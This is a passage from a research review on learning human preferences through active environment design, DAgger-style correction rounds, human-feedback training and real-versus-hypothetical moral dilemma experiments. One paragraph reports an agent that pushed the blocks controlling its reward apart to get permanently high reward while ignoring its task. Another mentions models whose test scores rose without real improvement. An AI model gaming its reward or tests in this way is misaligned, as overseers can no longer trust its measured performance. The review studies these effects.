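The learner also often picked unsolvable mazes, even though the regret objective is meant to avoid them. If an expert can't reach any goal but has room to walk around, it wanders at random, which shows that it doesn't prefer any reachable square to another. However, this expert was a program built to wander when it had nothing to gain. A person in the same maze might give up, or keep testing the walls for a way out.

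The guarantee relies on other assumptions about the expert. The reward function has to be a weighted sum of known features, but, as Rawat and Rust note, a list of features inevitably leaves out something the expert cares about. The learner also needs the correct value for how random the expert's choices are. If that value is wrong, part of the error remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner gets. The upper limit on that part grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is four times as high when the value is off by 20 percent as when it is off by 10.

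Villin and colleagues also tried selecting all the environments in advance, which would suit a study that participants attend only once. In the mazes, this worked worse than going through the environments in turn, so the saving seems to require participants who are available between rounds.

### Choosing where the expert starts

Moving walls is not always practical. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) have the learner choose only the state from which the expert starts. A driving simulator, for example, can easily begin just before a difficult junction. Choosing the starting state can speed up learning how to act in one environment, but it cannot resolve the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described, because that ambiguity remains even when the learner knows what the expert does from every state.

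The aim is a policy that is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, it loses less than ε compared with the best policy. The method, PAC-EIG, checks for each action the learner's current policy would take whether any alternative is better by enough to matter. It then picks the starting state from which a demonstration should reveal the most about these comparisons. Once one action is known to be better than another, the learner doesn't need to estimate exactly how much better.

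Bajgar and colleagues proved that as long as the policy falls short of the standard, there is a state where a demonstration is expected to provide at least a minimum amount of information. Since the learner's initial uncertainty is finite, the learner must eventually succeed. This was the first such guarantee for an active learner whose expert makes mistakes, but it allows for about nine trillion demonstrations on a 10-by-10 grid with five actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a fairly reliable expert (b = 4), and both ε and δ at 0.1. In simulations on grids of that size, a version of the method that concentrates on frequently visited states met the same standard within 50 queries, each about a single decision. On a smaller grid where the expert could start anywhere, an older method did about as well.

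The simulations also exposed a flaw in an earlier method, which started demonstrations where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. One grid contained a "jail" that no one could leave. No action there was better than any other, so the expert acted at random, and the earlier method kept starting demonstrations in the jail, which provided no useful information. PAC-EIG led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

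An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), compared full demonstrations with single decisions. A full demonstration taught the learner more than a single decision did, but less than an equal number of separate decisions, each made from a state the learner had chosen. The better method depends on whether the expert finds it easier to drive for a minute or to judge a series of unrelated snapshots. Both papers used programs as experts, so they could not measure which task is easier for a person.

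### Finding where a stated reward fails

Designers can also write a reward function themselves and use environments to check it. Usually they adjust it until the robot behaves well in a few test situations, then discover another where it doesn't. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the system look for such situations during development. The system treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, but reliable only in the environments the designer has seen.

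This approach again assumes the noisy-choice model, but with the designer choosing among reward functions instead of actions. The designer is more likely to write a reward function that produces better behaviour in the environments seen so far. The system uses this assumption to infer which true reward functions are plausible. It then proposes the environment that should narrow them down the most, and the designer revises the reward function to work there too.

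He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. The reward function combined six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. With simulated designers, this approach led to better reward functions than choosing environments at random or those with the most traffic and obstacles close to the car. In one case, the system proposed a road with only two other cars, where the current reward function made the car crash.

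The researchers then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own university to write reward functions over four rounds. With the final versions, the car broke fewer of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, when the system had chosen the environments. Several of the failures the experts rated most serious broke none of these rules. In some, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which a search for collisions would not have found.

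These experts were people, but they set weights on features instead of driving. The study shows that well-chosen environments help experts notice their own mistakes. It does not test whether someone's driving in such environments would reveal what they value.

### Putting people in the maze

Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, tested redesigned environments on people. They measured a layout by the number of moves someone can make before revealing which of two goals they are heading for. If both routes begin with the same four steps down a corridor, the number is four. A wall across the corridor may force people to choose a direction at the first step, which reduces the number to zero.

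The researchers first had 200 online workers move through small grids to assigned goals. They then tested two models on workers whose moves had not been used for training. A model that assumed everyone took a shortest path predicted 71 percent of moves, while a neural network trained on the other workers' moves predicted 84 percent. A layout designed to reveal people's goals on the assumption that they take shortest paths may therefore fail to do so in practice.

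A second experiment used 30 generated grids, each redesigned in several ways with up to 20 changes, and another 200 workers. In the layouts designed with the neural network, workers heading for different goals shared the fewest moves. A standard algorithm also identified their goals more accurately from the start of their routes.

This is good evidence that moving walls can make real people's goals easier to recognise. But the workers had been told where to go, and the algorithm only had to decide between two known goals. Finding an unknown number of goals, or learning how someone balances speed against safety, is much harder. The layouts also didn't respond to what each worker had done before, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when someone keeps blocking the route they just took. They might learn to expect the block, lose patience or start exploring out of curiosity.

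People who know that a learner is watching might also start teaching it. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), 60 online participants moved around a grid with three possible reward locations and were told which one was correct. Some earned a bonus for reaching it. Others earned one if a partner, who would see their moves but didn't know the location, later did well. The study's model predicts that people who want to show a goal may walk in loops. A learner that expects an efficient walker could mistake those loops for errors, or for a fondness for the squares along the way. The programs in the maze experiments had no audience, but when people know they are being watched, the learner's model has to allow for teaching.

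## How does the cycle of elicitation, training and testing work?

When a learner trained on people's behaviour acts on its own, its mistakes can lead it into situations that nobody demonstrated. Designers test the trained policy to find out which situations to put to people in the next round.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a learner copies how a person steers a car. The person stays in the middle of the lane, so almost all the examples come from there. Sooner or later the learner drifts towards the kerb. It has hardly any examples from near the kerb, so it may steer badly there and drift further.

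The damage depends on whether the learner can get back into its lane after leaving it. Suppose it steers five times a second and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the lane at each step. The table gives the average number of steps it spends outside the lane.

| Length of drive | Steps | If it never gets back | If it gets back within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 150 | 11 | 0.75 |
| 1 minute | 300 | 41 | 1.5 |
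| 2 minutes | 600 | 149 | 3 |

Each time the drive doubles in length, a learner that can't recover spends almost four times as long outside its lane, while one that can recover spends only twice as long.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general version. If the learner's action differs from the person's a fraction ε of the time in the states the person visits, and each of T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the learner's total penalty can exceed the person's by as much as T²ε.

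The limit falls to uTε if the learner has an error rate of ε in the states it reaches by itself, and if no single mistake adds more than u to the total cost when the person takes over straight afterwards. u is small when a car strays towards the kerb, but it can be as large as T when the car goes over a cliff, and then the second limit is no better than the first.

### DAgger

To make few errors in the states it reaches by itself, a learner needs examples from those states, and nobody knows which they are until it has acted. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the examples in rounds:

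1. A person drives, and the learner trains a policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The policy drives. For every state it reaches, the person indicates what they would have done, but the policy stays in control.
3. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier examples and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that did best in validation runs.

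The first policies are often so poor that they reach situations a better policy would never reach, and the person's answers about those situations are wasted. The person can therefore make some of the decisions in early rounds, for example half in the second round and a quarter in the third.

Ross and colleagues proved that, with unlimited driving in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT is enough for at least one of the policies to do worse than the person by at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy across all the states that came up. If the learner's model is too simple to copy the person in all those states, ε stays high however many rounds there are.

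One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human expert supplied the correct steering. Training on more laps of the expert's own driving didn't improve the learner's driving, because the laps were very similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger and one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. The experiment shows that the learner could recover from its own mistakes, but it used only one track, so it doesn't show how the learner would drive on others.

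In a second test, on the game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A policy trained only on the program's play often got stuck against obstacles, where the program had never been. Training on more of the program's play didn't help, but DAgger's later rounds included examples from those positions.

### Are rounds always necessary?

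Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the T² limit comes partly from how the learner's errors are measured. Older analyses count how often the learner's action differs from the person's. Many learners instead use the logarithmic loss, which is −log of the probability the learner gave to the person's actual action. Foster and colleagues proved that with this loss, training on a single batch can keep the gap between the learner's performance and the person's proportional to T.

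Their proof assumes that the person always does the same thing in the same state and that the learner's model can represent the person's policy exactly. Under those conditions, consulting the person during training can't improve the guarantee unless the designer knows more about the possible policies. Real people are less consistent, and Foster and colleagues show that when someone acts partly at random, the learner's shortfall relative to that person can again grow with T², unless mistakes are easy to recover from. They still expect rounds of consultation to help in practice and think that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

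Steering a real car is harder than the theory's simplest cases because the angle of a steering wheel can take any value. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with such continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that is stable when left alone. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of states prevent this exponential growth.

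Those demonstrations can also be collected without rounds. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies ways to make demonstrators explore more, and cites earlier work that added noise to their actions during the task. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), one person operates a robot while a second person disturbs the task, so the demonstration includes staged mishaps. The designer or the second person has to guess which mishaps will matter, whereas in DAgger they come from the learner's own mistakes.

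### Robots corrected in rounds

Robot learning still lacks examples of robots recovering from failure. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists failure and recovery data among six open challenges. Several teams tried to supply such examples in 2026 with variants of DAgger. A person watching a robot arm can't easily say what each joint should do at every moment, so in most of these variants the person takes over when something goes wrong and hands back control afterwards.

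In *Pixel-UMI*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) first recorded people doing tasks with grippers in their hands and cameras on their heads. A robot trained on 393 demonstrations of folding a box and 261 of hanging up a jacket averaged 7 percent progress across the two tasks, where progress is a score for the stages of a task completed. The researchers then let the robot try again while an operator corrected it, until they had 60 successful corrected attempts per task. They retrained it on all the data and repeated the process once. Average progress rose to 51 percent after the first round and 80 percent after the second.

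The second round could address mistakes that the robot had not got far enough to make in the first. Liu and colleagues also tried training only on the operator's interventions, leaving out the parts of each attempt that the robot had managed by itself. Progress with this method reached only 70 percent, so examples of the robot doing well were useful too.

But the rounds may not explain all of the improvement. The original demonstrations recorded how people moved but not how hard they pushed, and force matters when folding cardboard. The corrected attempts were the first examples recorded on the robot itself. Liu and colleagues did not collect 120 ordinary demonstrations on the robot for comparison.

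Park, Rasyad and colleagues (2026) did make such a comparison in *DreamVLA*, although their corrector was a program, not a person. The program had learned four tasks in a simulator by trial and error, using information that the learner, a simulated humanoid robot with a camera, did not have. When the learner failed, the software restored a random moment from the failed attempt, let the program take over from there, and kept the result only if the program succeeded. As Amin and colleagues had pointed out in theory, a demonstration helps most if it starts where the learner went wrong.

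The table shows how often the learner succeeded in 100 attempts at each task.

| Training examples | Pick up an object | Open a drawer | Press a button | Walk and pick up an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at once | 0 | 51 | 59 | 0 |
| 400, after one round | 17 | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| 600, after two rounds | 30 | 54 | 62 | 7 |
| 800, after three rounds | 54 | 60 | 69 | 18 |
| 800 at once | 0 | 54 | 57 | 0 |

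Corrections clearly helped the robot pick things up, raising its success rate from 0 to 54 percent, while four times as many clean demonstrations made no difference. With only 100 attempts per figure, the differences for the drawer and the button could be due to chance. A robot that grasps an object slightly wrong has to detect the error and adjust, whereas a roughly correct movement is often enough to press a button. Park and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that rounds of correction help when small errors ruin a task. They provide none about how well people would do in place of the program that made the corrections, and a person can't take over in the middle of a failed grasp as easily.

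### Looking for what the policy doesn't know

Corrections normally require a robot that tries and fails. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SteerUMI*, do without one. People carry out a task with handheld grippers, and the current policy receives the same camera images and predicts ten possible movements. The system compares the person's movement with the predictions, using the score

average distance from the person to the predictions − ½ × average distance between the predictions

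The second term keeps the system from raising an alarm when there are several good ways to do something. Suppose a person moves round the left side of a cup, and the path round the right side is 20 centimetres away. If all ten predictions go round the right side, the score is 20. If five go round each side, the average distance to the person is 10 and the average distance between two predictions is about 11, so the score is only 4.4.

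A high score means the policy probably can't handle the situation. An augmented-reality headset shows the operator where the score was high and which movements the policy predicted. In later attempts, operators deliberately return to those places and demonstrate what to do, staying fairly close to the predicted movements. The learner trains on the part of each demonstration that follows the alarm, mixed with an equal amount of older data.

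Over four rounds of cube stacking, guided collection raised the progress score to 94 percent, compared with 79 percent for ordinary demonstrations. On folding clothes, guided collection raised the score from 83 to 100 percent, while ordinary demonstrations left it slightly lower, at 78 percent. Both methods trained on the same number of demonstrations per round. However, guided demonstrations counted only if they set off the alarm. In cube stacking only about half did, so operators made roughly twice as many attempts.

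At first, each round of corrections on a real robot improved the policy more than a round with the handheld method. In cube stacking, the score after one round was 84 percent with the robot and 66 percent with the handheld method. After three rounds, the gap had narrowed to three points. The early advantage fits the theory behind DAgger, because a real robot reaches the states the policy leads to, while the handheld method relies on guesses about them.

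Xu and colleagues also let operators correct the policy however they liked, without seeing its predictions, and this made the policy worse. The table shows how often the policy completed each task.

| Task | Before the round | After free corrections | After guided corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Stacking cubes | 40% | 15% | 55% |

The researchers attribute the drop to free corrections that differed too much from what the policy already did, so that learning them disrupted its existing skills. DAgger's theory assumes one expert with one consistent policy, but a team of operators may have several ways of folding a shirt. The comparison covers only one round per task, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that more human data can make a policy worse.

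*RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem by filtering. People correct the robot by drawing a line or a point on its camera image, or by giving a rough direction. Even a successful corrected attempt may wander, so the system keeps only those that resemble expert demonstrations and don't take much longer. After two or three rounds, one policy's average success rate over three tasks had risen by 15.5 percent, and people stepped in 1.60 times on average instead of 2.86.

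### A complete cycle with people

People in the robot experiments showed what to do, whereas the ReQueST algorithm invents behaviour and asks people to judge how good it is. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* describes a full cycle with human participants at every stage where the original tests had used simulated ones. The agent had to collect three apples in a computer-generated arena. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and the agent could fall off the edge.

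Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to go everywhere and avoid the edge. Their 160 hours of play produced about ten million video frames. A neural network trained on these frames served as ReQueST's generative model, or learned simulator. The videos it generated even showed the gate opening.

Next, one contractor spent eight hours rating 500 short videos of random movements, all generated by the simulator. For each video, the contractor drew a curve from −1 to 1 showing how well things were going at each moment. A second network learned to predict these curves. ReQueST then generated 200 more videos, half with the highest predicted scores it could find and half with the lowest, which the contractor rated in two hours. The researchers stopped after these two rounds.

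Finally, the agent entered the real arena. It simulated 128 random courses of action, carried out the first half of the one with the highest predicted score, then repeated the process.

The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its attempts. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of which happened when contractors slipped while exploring. When the researchers removed the recordings of these falls and repeated the process, the agent was about equally safe.

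In another version, two movable blocks controlled the reward signal. The trial-and-error agent learned to push them apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and mostly ignored the apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, because it learned what counted as success from people's judgements rather than from the blocks.

When contractors labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral instead of drawing curves, the agent ate barely one apple. Only about ten of the 500 random videos showed an apple being eaten, so there were hardly any good moments to label. A curve can rise as the agent gets closer to an apple, so almost every video is informative. Performance levelled off after about 250 curves.

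However, people supplied less of the goal than this suggests. The researchers told contractors to base their curves on the distance to the nearest apple, so the network learned the researchers' instruction rather than the contractors' own preferences. An agent that followed those curves perfectly would have walked up to an apple and stood there, so the researchers hand-wrote a bonus for making an apple disappear. The test arenas came from the same generator as the training arenas, with different colours and positions. The experiment shows that the full cycle can work with imperfect human data, but test arenas with a new kind of danger would have been a harder test.

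### Questions written to defeat a model

People can also look for a learner's mistakes. In adversarial data collection for language models, they see the model's answers as they work and try to write questions that it gets wrong. Those questions, with the correct answers, become training data.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested a single round of this cycle in a large randomised study. Some workers tried to write questions that a model would answer wrongly, and others wrote questions without a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better than models trained on the ordinary ones when tested on other adversarial questions, but they did worse on a varied collection of tests from other sources. One likely reason is that people who look for one model's weaknesses write unusual questions and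 neglect common ones.

Repeating the process might help, because the target changes whenever the model improves. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) explores this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Over many rounds, workers tried to fool either a model that the researchers kept updating or one that never changed. They fooled the updated model less and less often, but fooled the fixed one about as often as before. This indicates that the updated model had become harder to fool, at least on the ten passages in the study, and not that the workers had become worse at fooling models.

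The number of human examples matters too. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), a program learned to imitate people's attacks from one round and produced 10,000 more. Training on these made a model more resistant to the attacks people wrote in later rounds when the program had about 1,000 human examples to imitate, but not when it had fewer than 500. The model also lost accuracy on the original round unless the program had at least 8,000 human examples.

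A language model can now write such examples. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) gives a model a sentence and a desired answer, and asks it for a second sentence that makes the answer correct. This works for questions whose answer follows from the text, but not for moral dilemmas. A designer can ask a language model for a hard dilemma but still has to present it to people to find out what they would choose.

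### What counts as a fair test

As the result for adversarial questions illustrates, a test that resembles the training data can show an improvement that doesn't exist elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, although the study trained the AI on dilemmas and did not record human behaviour. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training looked quite different from the test.

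The usual precaution is to hold some data back from training. A simulator records many frames a second, and neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if the designer holds back random frames, the learner has already seen something very close to each of them. Holding back whole scenarios is better. If the learner will have to deal with people who were not in the training data, the designer should hold back some participants as well.

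Even new scenarios share their designer's blind spots. A designer who never thought of a scooter falling over will leave it out of both the training and the test, so other people should write some of the test scenarios. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* includes such a test. Three of its authors wrote 680 examples and five other researchers in the field wrote 320 more, all without a model to write against.

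The researchers then removed 21 examples that too many crowd workers had answered wrongly. This makes sense when a question has a correct answer, but in a test of how people handle dilemmas it would remove the cases on which people disagree. A learner meant to predict people's choices has to be right about those cases too.

Natural cases, such as the San Francisco power failure for which Waymo was unprepared, can test a learner on situations nobody designed. But each recording shows only one response, so a learner that responds differently may be wrong or may have found an equally good solution. Designers also still need staged tests for rare events.

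### When to stop

A run of successful tests is weaker evidence than it seems. If a policy passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. This follows from the same reasoning as the earlier estimate of how long an observer must wait for a rare event. Robot experiments commonly use 20 tests, and passing all of them is compatible with a failure rate of 14 percent. To show with the same confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios, a designer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

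Repeated rounds can also make a policy look better than it is, because designers usually test after each round and keep the policy that scores best. Suppose 15 rounds produce 15 policies that all have a 50 percent chance of success, and each gets 20 trials. The best-scoring policy will succeed in about 69 percent of its trials on average, purely by luck. The designer should test the chosen policy again on scenarios that weren't used to choose it.

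Another possible sign that a further round would add little is that supervisors correct the learner less often. But this also happens if they become more tolerant or stop trying hard to find faults. Comparing the updated learner with a fixed one, as in the study of adversarial rounds, is a good way to rule out these explanations.

Designers who find a failure in their final test will want to collect more data about it. Once they do, the scenarios in that test become part of the training process, and the next version needs a final test that nobody has used yet.

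## Do people act in a constructed scenario as they would in life?

A final test on unused scenarios shows how well a learner predicts people's responses to constructed scenarios. Even a learner that predicts every response correctly could be wrong about what those people would do if the scenarios were real.

A scenario can match life in the average choice people make, in how well each person's answer predicts what they do, or in which factors affect the choice, such as the number of victims. It can match in one of these ways without matching in the others. Suppose 66 of 100 people say they would press a button, and 84 actually press it. The answers would help predict who pressed it if those 84 were all 66 who said yes plus 18 of the 34 who said no, but not if 84 percent of each group pressed it.

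### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer would receive 20 electric shocks. For each shock, a participant could pay £1 to cancel it, pay less to weaken it, or pay nothing. At the end, a random draw could multiply the remaining money by up to ten. Participants met the other volunteer, felt a mild sample shock, and watched the volunteer's hand react on video. The other volunteer was an accomplice and the video was a recording. The researchers excluded four other people who doubted the set-up.

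A separate group of 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep an average of £1.53, while participants with real money kept an average of £12.52. The researchers had also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74 percent expected participants to keep less when the shocks were real.

The form of the question probably explains part of the gap. People given the description had to say whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money. Someone who wanted to pay half could do so only in the real version. The average and spread of the answers to the description match what we would see if two people had kept everything and 24 had kept nothing.

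FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more detailed hypothetical versions: a longer text, a computer task with 20 decisions, and a copy of the real experiment in which only the money and shocks were imaginary. People kept more money as the versions became more detailed, and the last group kept about as much as the people with real money. That group had only 15 members, so a true difference of roughly £3 in either direction is possible. Since different people took part in each version, the experiment can't show whether someone's hypothetical answer predicts what that person does.

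### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether a person's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what that person does in a real one. Students rated ten written trolley-style dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other one mouse. An experimenter told them that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

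In the laboratory, 84 percent of people pressed the button, compared with 66 percent who said they would in the written version. People had earlier rated how much they approved of sacrificing one to save several, and these ratings predicted the written answers better than the real choices. Each step up in approval multiplied the odds of choosing to press by 2.14 in the written version and by 1.35 in the real one, and the latter effect could easily be due to chance. The ratings did predict how quickly people pressed the button, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

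People with more psychopathic traits were more likely to approve of sacrifices in the written dilemmas, and so were people who enjoy difficult thinking. Neither trait significantly predicted who pressed the button in the real choice.

The choice also did not seem fully real to participants, who said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55 percent sure that no shocks would come. Hindsight may have raised that figure, because by then the timer had run out without a shock.

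### Objections to the mouse experiment

In a commentary, Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. They compared the two groups directly and found no significant difference in how well the ratings predicted choices, but the study had only a 46 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that their data could not settle the matter, but added that the laboratory group was large enough to reveal any link as strong as the one in the written version.

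Participants had rated both options in each dilemma, and Plunkett and Greene (2019) argued that the original analysis should have used the difference between the two ratings, because a choice between two options should depend on that difference. Using it, they found a link with the real choice that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets replied that this treats a person who approves of both options like one who approves of neither. But the noisy-choice model does the same, because only the difference in value affects the choice. The data therefore fit a weak link at least as well as no link.

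Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley problems are meant to separate processes within a person's mind, and that expecting them to predict differences between people is like expecting an optical illusion to measure eyesight. This is a good defence of the dilemmas as psychology, but it doesn't help a learner that has to predict what someone will do. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) suggest that the dilemmas are better used to study how people judge others' decisions, because people rarely face such decisions themselves but constantly judge those who do. People's judgements are the right data for a learner that has to predict how the public will judge a car's behaviour.

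In the mouse experiment, people were readier to sacrifice one for several when the stakes were real, but this may not hold generally. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs that found the opposite. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, instead of five, lost a meal.

| Group | Said they would switch | Switched |
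|---|---|---|
| Mouse experiment | 66% | 84% |
| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets reply that the meals would not have been donated without the experiment, and that the children were far away. That may explain the difference, but a learner still can't correct written answers by adding a fixed number of percentage points.

### Shocks to people

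Bostyn and his colleagues later replaced the mice with people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants across two studies had to decide whether to let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third, and this time the shocks were real. Participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, and those answers moderately predicted what they did, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his essay about the work, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. The answers contain some information about individuals, but not enough to predict a particular person's choice with confidence.

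The gender of the people at risk had no significant effect on the choices, but Moral Machine users had a weak preference for saving women. The stakes were very different, so this doesn't prove that the preference disappears in real life.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mainly to share the pain fairly. Bostyn adds that the first decision did not predict the second. This is possible even though two-thirds made the same choice twice. If 79 percent of participants choose one of the options in each round and the two choices are unrelated, about a third will still switch.

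The second choice is a different state for a learner, because some people have already been hurt. If the record leaves out the earlier harm, a deliberate attempt to be fair looks like noise.

The participants' reasons were also more varied than the usual theories cover. One person thought the single volunteer was already unlucky to be sitting alone, while the other two had each other. Someone who spares the single volunteer for that reason makes the same choice as a deontologist but doesn't reason like one. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that researchers can infer a person's reasoning from their choice only if there are just two kinds of reasoning, each always favours the same option, and nobody makes mistakes. The earlier calculation that a single diversion makes a consequentialist 19 times as likely as a deontologist allowed for mistakes but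 relied on the other two assumptions.

### Does virtual reality help?

Real harm is hard to stage, so many researchers use virtual reality. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared virtual reality with text in traffic dilemmas. In the first study, 85 people chose which of two obstacles to spare, mostly animals or people of different ages. Some wore a headset and had about four seconds to decide, while others sat at a screen with no time limit. Everyone saw both a realistic road and a plain version in which words replaced the figures. In the second study, 93 people wore headsets and sometimes had as little as 1.2 seconds to decide.

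In all versions, participants saved children about 90 percent of the time and elderly people about 10 percent of the time. Elderly people were saved somewhat more often on the realistic road in the second study, perhaps because their age was harder to see. Age mattered less under severe time pressure, as we would expect if people were making more mistakes. The comparison between headset and screen was inconclusive for age, so moderate differences remain possible, but the overall pattern was clearly similar.

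*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers and reports some much larger gaps. Many involve the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone into its path. The table shows how many people in some of the studies chose or approved of sacrificing one person.

| Dilemma | Participants | Virtual reality | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
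| Trolley | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| Trolley | 60 | 82% | 77% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 62 | 63% | 10% |
| Footbridge | 82 | 53% | 18% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 43% | 31% |

In some of these studies, readers judged whether pushing was acceptable, while participants in virtual reality chose whether to push, so the gap may partly reflect the difference between judging and acting. That difference can't explain the whole gap, because readers in the first footbridge study in the table also said whether they would push, and only 10 percent said yes.

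Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that traffic dilemmas differ from classic ones because they mostly involve choosing whom to save, while in classic dilemmas saving more people means breaking a rule such as not killing. The medium may matter more when a person has to break a rule.

The virtual answers aren't necessarily closer to what people would do in life. Pushing a simulated person harms no one, and nobody can stage the footbridge dilemma for real to compare the results. The same problem affects choices about one's own safety. In one driving study in the review, 70 percent of participants were willing to sacrifice themselves when five to seven pedestrians were in danger, but the participants were in no real danger.

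Virtual reality is better at showing what people can do in the time available. In another study, drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility, and more than a third failed to steer away from five people even when the other path was empty. A learner that treated the failure as a preference would conclude that those drivers didn't care about the five people.

### When the format changes what matters

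In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) had 457 professional ethicists read descriptions or watch computer-generated videos of everyday traffic situations, such as a parent reaching a yellow light while driving a child to school. The ethicists then rated the driver's behaviour from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). The table shows how each change in the story affected the rating.

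| Change in the story | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| The driver has a good character instead of a bad one | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| The driver obeys a traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| The trip ends well instead of in a minor collision | +1.97 | +0.13 (not significant) |

A learner trained on the text ratings would infer that people prefer drivers who break the rules, while one trained on the video ratings would infer the opposite. Cecchini and colleagues have no convincing explanation for the reversal, and an earlier study with the same texts did not find it, so it may not replicate. The effect for collisions may have been weak in the videos because their opening scenes showed some drivers being cruel to a child or an animal, which could have distracted viewers from what followed.

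In a second study, 146 students watched similar scenes in a room with a 360-degree screen. All three factors had the expected effect, and character had by far the largest. This study had no text version, so it can't show what the immersion added.

Sütfeld and colleagues found that text and pictures gave similar results, perhaps because the word "child" conveys someone's age about as well as a picture does. A driver's character is harder to convey equally well in both formats. Cecchini and colleagues also asked people to judge someone else's driving, so their results don't show which format better predicts how people drive.

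### Hypothetical bias

Economists use the term *hypothetical bias* for the gap between what people say they would pay for something and what they actually pay. The stated amount is usually higher. In the experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, people who only imagined the situation said they would pay an average of £18.47 to protect the volunteer, about two and a half times the £7.48 paid by those with real money.

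Colman and colleagues attribute such results to a "hot-cold empathy gap", in which calm people underestimate how much strong feelings will change their choices. A simpler explanation is that people don't feel the loss of imaginary money.

If the simpler explanation is right, the bias distorts some of a learner's estimates much more than others. Suppose a train passenger gives a comfortable seat 6 points and a quiet carriage 3, and subtracts 1 point for every pound of the fare. Comfort is then worth £6 and quiet £3. If the passenger subtracts only 0.4 points for an imaginary pound, their answers will suggest £15 and £7.50. Both prices are too high, but comfort is still worth twice as much as quiet. A learner can therefore trust the ratio between two imagined features more than the price of either, as long as imagining the situation doesn't also exaggerate one of the features.

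This may be why hypothetical questions about money often work well. Evans and Brandt cite research suggesting that people make real and hypothetical financial decisions in similar ways, including choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. In the hypothetical version of that choice, both sums are imaginary. They also cite a meta-analysis of 82 studies in which people's hypothetical choices about sharing reliably predicted how much they cooperated, including when the stakes were real.

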